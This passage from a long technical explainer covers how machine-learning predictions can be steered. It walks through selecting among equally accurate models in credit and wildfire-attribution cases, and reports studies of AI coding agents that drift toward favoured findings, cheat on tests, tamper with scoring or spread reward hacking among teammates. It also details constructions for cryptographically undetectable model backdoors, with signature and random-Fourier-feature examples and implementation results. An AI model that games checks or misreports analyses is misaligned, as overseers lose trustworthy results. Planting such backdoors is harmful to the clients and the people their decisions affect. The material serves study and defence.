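One requirement concerned AUC, which measures how well a model ranks people. The tolerance applied to 1 − AUC, so if the best model had an AUC of 0.80, a 1% tolerance would admit only models with an AUC of at least 0.798.

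Two requirements concerned calibration. Calibration-in-the-large divides the average predicted probability by the actual frequency of the outcome. The calibration slope is the number b in

P(y = 1) = sigmoid(a + b·logit(p̂))

where logit turns the model's prediction p̂ into log-odds and sigmoid turns log-odds back into a probability. A slope below 1 means that the predictions are too extreme, and a slope above 1 means that they are bunched too close to 0.5. The ideal value of both measures is 1, and a model could be at most 0.1 further from it than the best model was.

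The last requirement concerned the impact ratio, the rate of favourable decisions in the least-favoured group divided by the rate in the most-favoured group. New York City requires audits of automated hiring tools to report this ratio, and the "four-fifths rule" in US federal hiring guidelines is based on it. A model failed if its ratio was significantly worse than the reference model's. The groups were men and women, plus racial groups in COMPAS and Adult. HELOC does not record these groups, so the check did not apply there.

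The next table gives reach at a 1% tolerance. The last two columns are derived from the increases Chou and colleagues report when they drop one requirement and keep the others.

| Dataset | Brier score only | All checks | All except AUC | All except calibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELOC | 12.8% | 9.3% | 12.7% | 9.3% |
| COMPAS | 38.4% | 22.9% | 32.7% | 23.1% |
| Adult | 4.6% | 3.4% | 4.6% | 3.4% |
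| German credit | 48.5% | 35.0% | 39.5% | 44.5% |

The extra checks cut reach by between a quarter and two-fifths. On HELOC and Adult, removing the AUC check returned reach almost exactly to its level before the extra checks. The impact ratio by itself therefore gave the people in Adult almost no protection. One person's decision hardly changes a group's approval rate, just as it hardly changes accuracy. Calibration mattered mainly on German credit.

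Evaluating models on more metrics helps because it shrinks the set of acceptable models, which excludes some manipulated choices along with many innocent ones. But the metrics don't show whether someone chose a model for its effect on a particular person.

### The wildfire estimate

Soft manipulation can also shift an estimate built from thousands of predictions. Chou and colleagues demonstrate this with the effect of climate change on California wildfires, a kind of estimate that may serve as evidence when someone sues a carbon emitter for damages. The quantity at issue is the fraction of attributable risk,

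FAR = 1 − p̄₁/p̄₀

where p̄₀ is how often extreme fire growth occurs in today's climate and p̄₁ is how often a model predicts it would occur in a pre-industrial one. A FAR of 0 means that climate change had no effect, and a FAR of 1 means that extreme growth would not have happened without it. A negative FAR means that climate change made extreme growth rarer.

The data cover 17,910 fire days from 2003 to 2020. On 380 of them, or 2.12%, a fire grew by more than 10,000 acres. The researchers trained models to predict these extreme days from weather, vegetation and terrain. They then altered the temperature, the dryness of the air and the moisture of dead vegetation to represent a pre-industrial climate, and gave the models the same days with these new values. To avoid testing a model on days it was trained on, they split the years into six blocks and predicted each block with a model trained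 on the other five.

The reference model, a CatBoost ensemble, gave a fraction of attributable risk (FAR) of 0.32. By that estimate, the pre-industrial climate would have produced about 258 extreme days instead of 380.

For soft manipulation, they searched 3,200 candidates from five families, leaving out TabPFN because it was too slow. For hard manipulation, they edited the leaf values of the reference model, applying the same changes to all six of its versions. Unlike in their experiments on individuals, they let the present-day predictions change, provided that the Brier score stayed within 1%, both overall and on each version's own training years. These are the ranges of FAR at a 1% tolerance:

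| Method | Brier score only | With extra metrics |
|---|---|---|
| Soft manipulation | −0.11 to 0.48 | 0.01 to 0.32 |
| Hard manipulation | −15.3 to 1.0 | 0.04 to 1.00 |

If a model only had to satisfy the Brier score, someone defending a carbon emitter could choose an honestly trained one whose predictions imply that climate change slightly reduced extreme fires. The extra metrics rule that out but still permit a FAR of 0.01, which would make the emitter's share of the blame negligible. They also rule out every model with a FAR above the reference value, so in this case they would restrict a plaintiff seeking a higher estimate more than a defendant seeking a lower one.

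Nobody would believe the lowest value for hard manipulation, a FAR of −15.3, because it implies extreme growth on about 35% of pre-industrial fire days. A manipulator would choose a plausible value instead, and the range is wide enough that almost any plausible value is available.

The estimate is so easy to move because there are no recorded outcomes for the pre-industrial climate. All the performance measures use present-day fires, so they constrain the pre-industrial half of the comparison only indirectly. The extra metrics were also looser here than on the other datasets. There was no impact ratio, since fires have no protected groups. The usual AUC rule would have excluded every model, including the reference, so Chou and colleagues accepted any model with an AUC within 0.01 of the best one.

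Lawsuits often concern one event, so the researchers also calculated a FAR for each of the 380 extreme days by comparing a model's two predictions for that day. On 89% of the days, some model in the Rashomon set reversed the sign of the reference model's estimate. The extra metrics reduced this to 72%. On 69% of the days, some model gave a FAR above 0.5, meaning that climate change more than doubled the risk. Courts typically treat a doubling of risk as the threshold for holding climate change "more likely than not" responsible. With the extra metrics, the share of days fell to 36%.

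The 89% and the 69% must overlap on at least 58% of the extreme days. On those days, the models within tolerance include one that estimates climate change lowered the risk and another that estimates it more than doubled the risk. Each side's expert could then bring to court an honestly trained model that supports their side. With the extra metrics, the guaranteed overlap is only 8%, although the real overlap may be larger.

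### Deniability

A developer accused of soft manipulation has a good defence, since an honest developer could have produced the same model. Ganesh and colleagues distinguish choices that developers make intentionally, by convention or arbitrarily, and give the random seed as their example of an arbitrary one. If the model trained with seed 17 rejects an applicant and the one trained with seed 18 approves them, nobody can object to seed 18 in itself. The developer can truthfully describe the rest of the work as "model search", which is routine. Retraining from the disclosed code and data reproduces the model, so an auditor would need the record of the discarded models, or a plan that the developer had registered before seeing any results.

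Scientists know this problem as p-hacking, which means trying one analysis after another and reporting only the one that yields a statistically significant result. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) describes it in studies that use language models to process data. A researcher can try different models and settings until the desired finding appears, and a reader who reruns the reported settings may well get the same finding. The rerun makes the result look more trustworthy, but it doesn't show how the researcher chose those settings.

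A reversal should seem more suspicious when fewer equally good models share it. If 40% of the models within tolerance approve an applicant whom the reference model rejects, an honest developer choosing among them at random would have had a 40% chance of picking one that approves the applicant. If only one model in 275 approves the applicant, the approval is harder to explain, and an investigator could discover how rare it is by training a pool of models. But a model that decides thousands of cases will be in a small minority on some of them by chance. The rarity is good evidence of manipulation only if there was already a reason to single out that applicant, such as a family connection to the developer.

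Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, propose a measure called the m-value for this kind of comparison in statistical research. It is the probability that a defensible analysis of the same data would give a result at least as extreme as the reported one. They estimate it by having AI agents run thousands of analyses, which cost about $100 for one question. They applied it to a study in which 42 teams of researchers had analysed the same data on immigration and support for the welfare state. If the teams had reported typical analyses, about 5% of the results would have had an m-value below 0.05, but 13.5% did. This excess suggests selective reporting in the group, but it does not identify the teams responsible.

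Chou and colleagues concede that it may be impossible to tell how common adversarial selection is, but they argue that some parties have an incentive to do it. Opponents in a lawsuit want favourable models by definition, and a bank gains from a risk model that assigns its loans a lower risk of default. For the bank example, they cite a US Senate report on JPMorgan Chase's "whale trades", the derivatives bets that lost the bank billions of dollars in 2012.

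### Selection by coding agents

Soft manipulation doesn't require a dishonest developer if software chooses the model. The coding agents that Chou and colleagues worry about could also pick a model because it gives a convenient result, without editing anything, and the developer would then present that model in good faith.

Agents already carry out this kind of search. *Auto-MD-bench* (2026) tested four agents on medical prediction tasks, where they chose the model families, features and validation methods. Boosted tree ensembles appeared in 76–89% of their valid experiments. Two of the agents averaged predictions over several seeds or data splits in 89% of experiments, which would limit soft manipulation because it leaves less to gain from choosing a lucky seed. Another agent, AI Scientist v2, relied on a single validation split in 37% of experiments, which makes it more likely that a model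 looks best by luck.

An agent may also favour a result without being told to. Miao and colleagues gave agents a dataset, a question and a paragraph stating a belief, such as that immigration weakens support for the welfare state. They told every agent to analyse the data rigorously and did not ask for any particular finding. Each agent fitted 100 statistical models in ten rounds and chose one to report. In the first round, agents with opposite beliefs got nearly the same results. Their results moved apart as they chose which models to try next, and choosing which one to report widened the gap further. On the immigration question, the final gap was 72% as large as the gap between human researchers with opposing views.

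An AI reviewer found no major errors in 86% of the 160 analysis reports, and a majority of human experts passed 78% of a sample of 40. A run took about 15 minutes and cost $1.68, so even a developer with a small budget could repeat it many times.

Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) ran nearly 5,000 analyses with four language models in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*. Telling an agent that a hypothesis was plausible or implausible had a modest effect, but encouraging it to look for support had a much larger one. Analyses supported the hypothesis 34 to 66 percentage points more often when agents were most strongly encouraged to find support than when they were told that the hypothesis was implausible.

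Even an explicit instruction to select a favorable result does not always work. *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (2026) told two agents to choose, from several defensible approaches, the one whose result was closest to a hypothesis. The instruction barely changed their estimates. One agent mainly changed its verdict on whether similar evidence supported the hypothesis.

*Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale* (2026) describes an example from ordinary work, in which an agent helped staff analyse experiments comparing two versions of a product. In several sessions, it recommended ways to obtain a positive result, such as removing the readings from unfavourable days. All this evidence concerns statistical conclusions, and none of these studies tested whether an agent would choose a classifier to benefit one person. But the steps are much the same, and an agent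 has the information it needs to make such a choice if it can see both the target's score and the result its user hopes for.

General measurements of cheating vary widely between agents. In early December 2026, the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests by the AI security company Gray Swan, showed that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs on ordinary tasks, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%, and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reported a rate of 62.8% for the older Gemini 3.8 Flash. Cheating in these tests includes tampering with the scoring system and crossing a boundary the agent should respect. Soft manipulation might not count, because each step is normal practice and only the reason for the final choice is improper. A low rate is therefore weak evidence that an agent will not select models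 this way.

Rates measured on agents working alone may also understate the problem in teams. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. When told that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% of agents cheated before seeing any teammate's work. Among those that saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated. If agents that search for models share a record of what has worked, one agent's convenient choice could spread to the whole team.

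Software can record every model an agent tries, which makes agents easier to investigate afterwards than human developers. Bertran and colleagues had an AI auditor read the complete transcript of each run, including the code and intermediate results. It rejected more than half of the runs in which they had encouraged the agent to seek confirmation, compared with less than a quarter of the others. Many of the confirmation-seeking runs still passed, and an auditor can only read the transcripts if the developer keeps them and hands them over.

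## Backdoors built from digital signatures

A backdoor lets a supplier choose, after delivering a model, which of its decisions to change. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues imagine a bank that hires a company called Snoogle to train a loan classifier. The classifier uses a customer's name, age, income, address and requested loan amount to decide whether to approve the loan. The bank tests it on held-out data and finds it accurate. But Snoogle has built in a way to get any application approved by changing a few of its least important details, and it secretly sells this as a "profile-cleaning" service. It might tell a customer who wants $20,000 to request $20,013.57 instead.

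### The definition of a backdoor

Formally, a backdoor is a pair of algorithms, Backdoor and Activate. Suppose that a classifier returns +1 to approve a loan and −1 to reject it. Backdoor is a training procedure that returns a classifier h̃ together with a backdoor key bk. Activate takes an input x and the key, and returns an altered input x′ such that

‖x − x′‖ ≤ γ and h̃(x′) = −h̃(x)

The first condition limits the size of the change to γ, under a chosen measure of distance. The second requires the change to reverse the decision. Both must hold for every x in a stated set, which in the constructions below contains all possible inputs. In a variant for models that output a score, the key holder also chooses which extreme the score should move to.

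Activate changes only the input, so Snoogle could still use the backdoor even if the bank allowed no changes to the model after delivery. The definition's security parameter n sets how hard the backdoor is to break, much as a password's length sets how hard it is to guess. A separate requirement is secrecy, which here means black-box undetectability. Nobody who can only query the model can feasibly tell h̃ from an honestly trained classifier h.

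### A checksum as the switch

The simplest backdoor uses a password. Computers store numbers as binary digits, or bits, and changing the last bit of a whole number changes its value by only 1. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues, 2024) describes a model that checks for a password in these least significant bits of the input. If the password is there, the model returns an answer that the attacker has written in the same bits. Otherwise it makes its ordinary prediction.

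Goldwasser and colleagues begin with a similar design that uses a checksum, a condition computed from the whole input. They divide the numbers in the input into n groups, I₁ to Iₙ, and choose a random secret bit vᵢ for each group. Every number xⱼ contributes one bit, b(xⱼ). The checksum holds if

⊕ b(xⱼ) over all j in Iᵢ equals vᵢ, for every group i

where ⊕ gives 1 if an odd number of the bits are 1, and 0 otherwise. Goldwasser and colleagues use each number's sign as its bit, but its last binary digit works equally well and is less noticeable on a loan application. The condition is then simply that the sum of the numbers in each group must be odd or even, as the secret bit dictates.

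Here is a small example with three pairs of figures.

| Figures on the application | Required sum | Actual sum | Change needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income $52,000, savings $8,000 | odd | even | savings become $8,001 |
| Rent $1,150, debts $3,275 | even | odd | debts become $3,276 |
| Car value $9,501, card limit $4,000 | odd | odd | none |

One more figure determines the model's answer. If an odd loan amount means "approve", the customer asks for $20,001 instead of $20,000. In total, the manipulation changes the application by three dollars.

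With n groups, the attacker needs at most n changes to satisfy the checksum and one more to set the answer. The probability that any given application satisfies the checksum by accident is 2⁻ⁿ. That is one in eight with the three groups in the example, which the bank would soon notice, but about one in a trillion with 40 groups. This holds even though real applications are full of round numbers, because the randomness comes from the secret bits.

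To install the backdoor, Snoogle runs the checksum alongside the original network and adds a switch at the end. The switch outputs the original prediction if the checksum fails and the attacker's answer if it passes. Neural networks can carry out any such logical operation, so the combined model is still a neural network.

This version would already survive testing by queries, since each query has only a tiny chance of satisfying the checksum. But the secret leaks easily. The secret bits are part of the network, so anyone who reads it can find the backdoor and use it. Triggered applications also reveal the bits, so Snoogle's customers could start selling the service themselves. One such application is enough for someone who knows the groups, because its sums are odd or even exactly where the secret requires, and someone who doesn't know them can work out the rule from enough examples.

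### Replacing the checksum with a signature

A digital signature solves the problem of leaks because the information needed to check one is not enough to make one. A signature scheme has three algorithms:

- Gen creates a private signing key sk and a public verification key vk.
- Sign uses sk to compute a signature σ for a message m.
- Verify uses vk to accept or reject σ as a signature of m.

Phone makers use signatures to protect software updates. The phone contains the verification key and installs only updates that the maker has signed. A thief who extracts that key can use it to check updates but not to sign a malicious one.

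The security property is called unforgeability. In a strongly unforgeable scheme, an attacker who has vk and can obtain signatures on as many messages as they like still has only a negligible chance of producing a new valid pair of message and signature in feasible time. A pair counts as new even if the key holder has already signed the message, as long as the signature is different.

Goldwasser and colleagues treat every input as having three parts, x = (w, y, σ). The main content is w, y is a single bit that stands for the desired answer, and σ is a string of n bits where a signature can go. The backdoored model is

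h̃(w, y, σ) = (−1)^y if Verify(vk, (w, y), σ) accepts

h̃(w, y, σ) = h(w, y, σ) otherwise

The backdoor key is the signing key sk, which is not in the model.

In a normal application, the positions reserved for y and σ hold ordinary data, such as the last digits of amounts. This data is not a valid signature, so Verify rejects it, and the applicant gets the decision that the clean model h would make.

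A paying customer sends the application to Snoogle. Snoogle leaves w unchanged, sets y to 0 for approval, signs w and y together, and writes the signature into the last n bits. This changes at most n + 1 bits. When the customer submits the result, Verify accepts the signature, and the model returns (−1)⁰ = +1 whatever h would have decided. The signature is valid only for this w, so if the customer later corrects their income, verification fails and the application gets an ordinary decision.

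### Why testing finds no difference

Goldwasser and colleagues prove (Theorem 2.1) that if one-way functions exist, every training procedure has a backdoor that is black-box undetectable and non-replicable. A one-way function is easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. The standard candidate is multiplying two large primes, since nobody knows a fast way to recover the primes from the product on an ordinary computer. No one has proved that one-way functions exist, but much of modern cryptography depends on them, and Bogdanov and colleagues call their existence a minimal assumption. Any one-way function is enough to build a strongly unforgeable signature scheme.

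The proof of undetectability relies on h and h̃ being able to differ only on inputs that contain a valid signature. Suppose a tester without the signing key had an efficient method for finding an input on which they differ. That input would contain a signature that the tester had forged. An attacker could then break the signature scheme by attaching its verification algorithm to a model of their own, running the tester's method on the result, and extracting the forged signature from the input it finds. If the scheme is unforgeable, no such method exists.

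This argument holds even if the tester has the full description of h̃, including the verification key, rather than only query access. The tester still cannot feasibly find an input on which the two models differ. Comparing the delivered model with a trustworthy clean copy would therefore reveal no difference, unless the test cases happened to include an application that Snoogle had already signed.

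The backdoor preserves accuracy for the same reason. Ordinary applications almost never contain valid signatures, because otherwise people could forge signatures by collecting applications. On ordinary data, the Brier score, the AUC and group approval rates therefore differ only negligibly between the two models. Tightening the tolerance of the Rashomon set might exclude a model that someone had edited or selected, but it would not exclude the backdoored model.

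The guarantee applies only to data collected without Snoogle's help. Once customers use the service, some will default on loans that the clean model would have refused. If enough of them do, the bank could see its losses rise. It would then know that something was wrong, but not what, and it would not notice a few such customers a year among its ordinary defaults.

The theorem covers every training procedure, including those designed to make models resist small changes to the input. Even without a backdoor, many classifiers have adversarial examples, which are slightly altered inputs that they misclassify. If the bank insists on a training method that provably prevents adversarial examples, Snoogle can still deliver a model that no efficient black-box test can distinguish from a robust one, even though every application has a nearby version that gets the opposite answer.

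### Why seeing triggered inputs does not help

A backdoor is non-replicable if seeing triggered inputs does not help anyone make new ones. The formal definition compares an adversary that has only the backdoored model with one that can also request triggered versions of as many inputs as it can process in feasible time. Each tries to produce two nearby inputs that the model classifies differently, and the second may not reuse a triggered input it received. The backdoor is non-replicable if the second adversary's chance of success is at most negligibly higher than the first's.

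The definition has to be comparative because the original model may have adversarial examples of its own, and no signature scheme can stop people from finding those.

To prove that the signature backdoor qualifies, Goldwasser and colleagues show that the first adversary can imitate the second. It generates a new pair of keys, replaces Snoogle's verification key in the model with its own, and runs the second adversary's method on the resulting model. Whenever the method needs a triggered input, the first adversary signs one itself. The resulting pair of inputs cannot depend on a new valid signature, since producing one would require forgery. The pair must therefore exploit a weakness of the original model, which the first adversary has found without seeing any of Snoogle's work.

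Snoogle therefore keeps its monopoly on producing signed applications. A customer can resubmit an identical copy of a signed application but cannot adapt it for a relative. A bank investigator who seizes a thousand signed applications cannot use them to produce a new one. But if the investigator finds the verification key in the model, they can check the signatures, and a valid signature is very strong evidence that someone with the signing key prepared that application.

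### What the attacker needs

Someone who reads the model may recognise the verification algorithm and realise that the model has a backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues accept this in their main construction and do not try to hide the algorithm. They also describe building the verifier from signature schemes based on lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. These verifiers fit into a network only four layers deep, so a deeper network would need no extra layers. The result looks more like an ordinary trained network, but they have no proof that an inspector couldn't recognise the verifier.

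Human reviewers often miss hidden code. *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (Childress, Collyer and Knapp, 2025) cites a study in which only 37% of professional reviewers noticed a malicious component that researchers had added to a network's structure. *Architectural Backdoors in Vision-Language Model Supply Chains via Representation Steering* (Briglia, Maljkovic and colleagues, 2026) argues that such components are even harder to find in models that process both images and text, because these models combine many modules. A signature verifier is probably easier to spot, because it requires a lot of cryptographic code that has no obvious purpose in a loan model.

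Finding the verifier would not necessarily prove that the supplier intended to manipulate predictions, because signature checks also have legitimate uses. *Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks* (Ngo, Chattopadhyay and Maitra, 2025) proposes using the same kind of mechanism as a watermark, so that a company can prove a stolen model is its own. A supplier caught with a verifier in its model could say it was a watermark.

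Collins, Cumberland and colleagues (2026) explain in *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* that a signature backdoor can contain any rule because its guarantee concerns only the model's behaviour. A supplier who expects a competent inspection needs a white-box undetectable backdoor, in which every parameter looks like the product of honest training. Some constructions achieve this by tampering with the random numbers used in training. Kalavasis and colleagues instead hide a signature verifier by scrambling the whole program, but this requires honest suppliers to scramble their models too, and Bogdanov and colleagues consider such methods far from practical.

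The attacker must also control enough of the input to hold a signature, which makes the loan example less realistic than it seems. Ed25519, a common signature scheme, produces 512-bit signatures. Varying a loan amount by up to $50 in either direction, to the cent, gives about 10,000 possibilities, which can encode only about 13 bits. An application with five short fields has no room for the rest unless the customer can enter a suspiciously random string somewhere. Photographs, scanned documents and long texts have much more room.

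The signature must also reach the model intact. A bank could erase anything hidden in the last digits by rounding every amount to the nearest $100 before passing the application to the model. Further training is less likely to help, since most natural versions of the signature backdoor survive it.

### An implementation for images

Ngo and colleagues built a working version for image classification in 2025. They used ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, with two public image datasets, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. CIFAR-10 has 32×32-pixel images in ten categories. ImageNet's images are larger, and they scaled them to 224×224 pixels.

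To trigger the backdoor, the attacker combines a text of their choice and the image's true category into a short message, signs it, and writes the message and signature into the least significant bits of chosen pixels. This changes each colour value by at most 1 on a scale from 0 to 255, a difference people cannot see. A separate program next to the network extracts the bits and checks the signature. If the signature is valid, the program swaps two of the network's scores so that a wrong category gets the highest score.

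The table shows the accuracy on images that contain a valid message and signature. A low figure in the last column means the attack worked.

| Images | Signature scheme | Clean model | Backdoored model, signature in the wrong pixels | Backdoored model, signature in the right pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Ed25519 | 92.29% | 92.29% | 0.80% |
| ImageNet | Ed25519 | 80.11% | 80.11% | 1.03% |
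| ImageNet | Dilithium2 | 80.11% | 80.11% | 1.03% |

The hidden bits barely affect the clean model's accuracy, which was 92.26% on unaltered CIFAR-10 images and nearly the same on altered ones. However, a single wrong pixel disables the trigger. Ngo and colleagues assume that the attacker can alter the raw image that the model receives, but a service that compressed or resized images on arrival would probably destroy the signature.

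Dilithium2, a signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers, has signatures of 2,420 bytes, or 19,360 bits. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, so at one bit per value it can hold an Ed25519 signature but not a Dilithium2 one. A scaled ImageNet image has 150,528 values and can hold either.

The backdoor's main drawback is that it slows the model down. With Dilithium2 on ImageNet, extracting and checking the signature made the total time up to 25.8 times as long as an ordinary ResNet-18 prediction. The relative slowdown was smaller for larger networks, and Ngo and colleagues expect that extracting the bits in parallel would reduce it. For now, the delay could reveal the backdoor, because the formal guarantee covers only the model's outputs and a tester with black-box access can also measure its response time. The program has to look for a signature in every image, so the model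 would be slow even on ordinary ones.

The implementation also seems to protect less against copying. In the construction of Goldwasser and colleagues, the signature covers the rest of the input, so it does not work on a different input. Ngo and colleagues sign only the chosen text and the category. Unless the text is tied to the particular image, someone with one triggered image could copy the least significant bits of all its pixels into another image of the same size and trigger the backdoor there. Signing a digest of the remaining pixels would prevent this.

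## Backdoors hidden in a model's random numbers

In the second construction of Goldwasser and colleagues, the supplier runs the agreed training program on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers that the program uses. This adds no component to the model, such as a signature verifier, that an inspector might recognise. If certain lattice problems are as hard as cryptographers think, no feasible inspection could distinguish the resulting model from an honest one, even with access to every weight and all the training data.

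### Random Fourier Features

The construction applies to one training method, Random Fourier Features, which Ali Rahimi and Benjamin Recht introduced in 2007. Kernel methods classify a case by its similarity to the training cases, which becomes slow when there are many of them. Random Fourier Features approximates those comparisons with a neural network that has a single hidden layer. For inputs made up of D numbers, training has three steps:

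1. Draw m random directions g₁, …, gₘ. Each is a list of D numbers from the standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. For each direction, also draw a random phase bᵢ between 0 and 1.
2. Turn every input x into m features, cos(2π(gᵢ·x + bᵢ)).
3. Train a linear classifier on the features, which gives each one a weight wᵢ.

The finished model approves or rejects an application according to the sign of

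Σᵢ wᵢ cos(2π(gᵢ·x + bᵢ))

Each feature is a wave that rises and falls between 1 and −1 as x moves along gᵢ. A weighted sum of enough random waves can represent a complicated boundary between approvals and rejections. Training sets only the weights and leaves the directions as the random number generator produced them, so anyone who inspects the model expects the directions to look like noise.

### Directions that share a secret

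The supplier picks a backdoor key, a list of D numbers, most of them zero. It then draws each direction g from a distribution that resembles the normal one, except that g·key is always very close to a half-integer, such as −1.5, 0.5 or 2.5.

To activate the backdoor, the key holder adds the key to the input. Each feature becomes

cos(2π(g·(x + key) + b)) = cos(2π(g·x + b) + 2π(g·key)) ≈ −cos(2π(g·x + b))

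because a cosine repeats after every full turn of 2π, and a half-integer number of turns reverses its sign. If g·x + b is 0.1 and g·key is 0.5, for example, the feature goes from cos(0.2π) = 0.81 to cos(1.2π) = −0.81.

Here is a model with three features and an applicant whom it rejects.

| Weight | g·x + b | Feature before | g·key | Feature after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.10 | 0.81 | 0.5 | −0.81 |
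| 1 | 0.30 | −0.31 | −1.5 | 0.31 |
| 0.5 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 2.5 | −0.95 |

The weighted sum is −0.64 before the change and 0.64 after it, so the rejection becomes an approval. This works whatever weights the model learns, because flipping the sign of every feature flips the sign of the sum.

In practice the products are only close to half-integers, so the new sum differs from an exact reversal by a small error. An applicant whose original sum is closer to zero than the size of this error might keep the same decision. Goldwasser and colleagues therefore assume that the classifier leaves some margin around zero, and note that standard methods for finding adversarial examples could handle the remaining cases.

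The key changes few of the numbers in an input. With D = 10,000, the supplier can use a key with 100 non-zero entries and a length of 20 (the square root of the sum of its squared entries).

### Why the tampered directions look random

Each direction can be treated as a point in D-dimensional space. Untampered directions form a round cloud, while tampered ones lie in thin parallel layers perpendicular to the key, which is why cryptographers call the distribution "Gaussian pancakes". For a key of length 20, the layers are 1/20 = 0.05 apart, in a cloud with a standard deviation of 1.

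Someone who knows the key can look at the cloud from the side and see its layers. From almost any other angle, the layers overlap and the cloud looks round. Averages, variances and correlations don't reveal the layers either, because slicing the cloud this finely barely changes them. Many existing backdoor detectors search for directions with unusual variance, and Goldwasser and colleagues explain that such methods cannot find the layers.

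The evidence that no other fast method can find them comes from a problem called Learning With Errors (LWE), which Oded Regev introduced in 2005. Someone holds a secret list of whole numbers s and publishes many pairs, each consisting of a random list a and the value

a·s + e (mod q)

where e is a small random error and "mod q" means keeping only the remainder after division by q. With s = (3, 5), a = (2, 4) and q = 17, the product is 26, which leaves 9, and an error of 1 makes the published value 10. Without the errors, ordinary algebra would recover s from a few pairs. With them, each step of the algebra amplifies the errors until they drown the answer. It appears to be hard even to tell the pairs from purely random numbers.

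In Continuous Learning With Errors (CLWE), which Bruna, Regev, Song and Tang introduced in 2021, the lists contain real numbers. Each sample is a list y from the standard normal distribution together with

z = γ(y·u) + e (mod 1)

where u is a secret direction of length 1 and γ is a scaling factor. The task is to tell these samples from ones in which z is a random number between 0 and 1. Keeping only the samples with z close to ½ yields lists y that form pancakes, and the backdoor key is γu.

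Both problems are linked to lattices. A lattice is defined by a few basis vectors, and its points are all the whole-number combinations of them. The same lattice can have different bases, and if the basis vectors are long and nearly parallel, it is hard to work out from them how close together the points are. Finding a short vector between lattice points is easy in two dimensions, but in hundreds of dimensions the best known general methods are infeasibly slow. Bruna and colleagues proved that a fast algorithm for CLWE would yield a fast quantum algorithm for finding approximately short vectors in any lattice, including the hardest ones. Collins and colleagues describe a later proof that goes directly from LWE to CLWE and does not need a quantum computer.

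The last step extends the argument from directions to models. If a detector could tell backdoored models from clean ones, someone with a set of suspicious directions could run steps 2 and 3 of the training on them, then run the detector on the finished model to find out whether the directions were pancakes. A fast detector would therefore solve CLWE, and with it the lattice problems. Giving the detector the training data as well doesn't help, because the data contain no information about the key.

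Goldwasser and colleagues prove in Theorem 2.2 that if worst-case lattice problems are hard for quantum computers, then Random Fourier Features has a backdoor that no polynomial-time algorithm with white-box access can detect. For any data distribution and any constant c > 0, there is such a backdoor whose trigger changes at most Dᶜ of the D numbers in an input, with the length of the change also at most Dᶜ.

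Checking the data and the training code does not reveal the backdoor, because the supplier changes neither. Even if the client demanded a mathematical proof that the supplier ran the agreed program on the agreed data, a backdoored model would pass unless the client also certified the random numbers. As with the signature backdoor, requiring a training method that resists adversarial examples does not help the client detect this one.

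An inspector with unlimited computing power could still try every possible key until the layers appeared.

### A variant with ReLU units

Goldwasser and colleagues also sketch a backdoor for a network of rectified linear units (ReLUs), a very common component of neural networks. A ReLU returns positive inputs unchanged and returns 0 for all others. Each feature in this network is max(0, gᵢ·x), and the model outputs "yes" if the average of the features exceeds a threshold.

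The supplier draws directions that vary slightly too much along a secret direction ν, which has length 1 and few non-zero entries. The variance along ν is 1 + θ, compared with 1 for an untampered generator. The key holder activates the backdoor by adding λν to the input, for some number λ. For an ordinary input of length 1, the average feature is about 0.40. With θ = 1 and λ = 2, the variance of gᵢ·(x + λν) is about 1 + 4 × 2 = 9, which triples the standard deviation and raises the average feature to about 1.20. Goldwasser and colleagues reason that a sensible threshold is at most about 1, so the answer becomes "yes". This backdoor cannot turn a "yes" into a "no".

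The backdoor is undetectable if the Sparse PCA problem is hard. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions in which data vary most, and the Sparse PCA problem is to tell whether a set of vectors has slightly more variance along a hidden direction with few non-zero entries. This problem is hard if the planted clique conjecture is true. The conjecture concerns a network of n people in which each pair is acquainted with probability ½, except for a hidden group who all know one another. It states that if the group is much smaller than √n, no polynomial-time algorithm can reliably detect it.

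The key holder's only advantage in this example is that the change made with the key affects few of the input's numbers. Without the key, anyone can triple the average feature, from 0.40 to 1.20, by multiplying every number in the input by 3, because the network has no constant terms. For an input of length 1, that is a change of length 2, exactly as long as the one made with the key.

### The 2026 implementation

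The 2022 paper did not include code. In September 2026, Collins and colleagues published an implementation of the Random Fourier Features backdoor that uses only NumPy and SciPy, two standard Python numerical libraries, so planting the backdoor requires no cryptographic software.

The difficult part is drawing the directions, and the paper gives two samplers for it. The rejection sampler draws an honest direction, computes its product with the key plus a small error, and keeps the direction only if the result is close enough to a half-integer. With a tolerance of 0.1 it keeps about a fifth of them, but with much smaller tolerances it would need tens of millions of draws. The exact sampler picks one of the layers, favoring the middle ones, and then draws a point inside it, so it discards no draws. It scored 1.000 on a measure of how tightly the products cluster at half-integers, compared with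 0.960 for the rejection sampler.

The main test used inputs of 64 numbers, a key with 10 non-zero entries, 1,200 features and 6,000 training cases. The backdoored model was 68.8% accurate and a clean model 68.4%. Adding the key reversed 86.9% of decisions, well short of the near-certain reversal stated in the theorem.

Collins and colleagues traced the shortfall to the tolerance. The possible error in the weighted sum grows with √m times the tolerance. With m = 1,200 and a tolerance of 0.1, that is about 3.5, which is large for weights with a combined length of 1. With a tolerance of 0.001, it is 0.035, and the key reversed 99.8% of decisions with the rejection sampler and 99.9% with the exact one. The rate was at least 99.9% in ten configurations where the key covered 8% to 50% of the input.

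They ran six statistical tests to look for traces of the backdoor. Three checked whether the directions' entries follow a normal distribution and whether any combination of entries has unusual variance. The other three compared the two models' scores, their rates of positive answers and the spread of their confidence. None found a significant difference at the 5% level with either tolerance.

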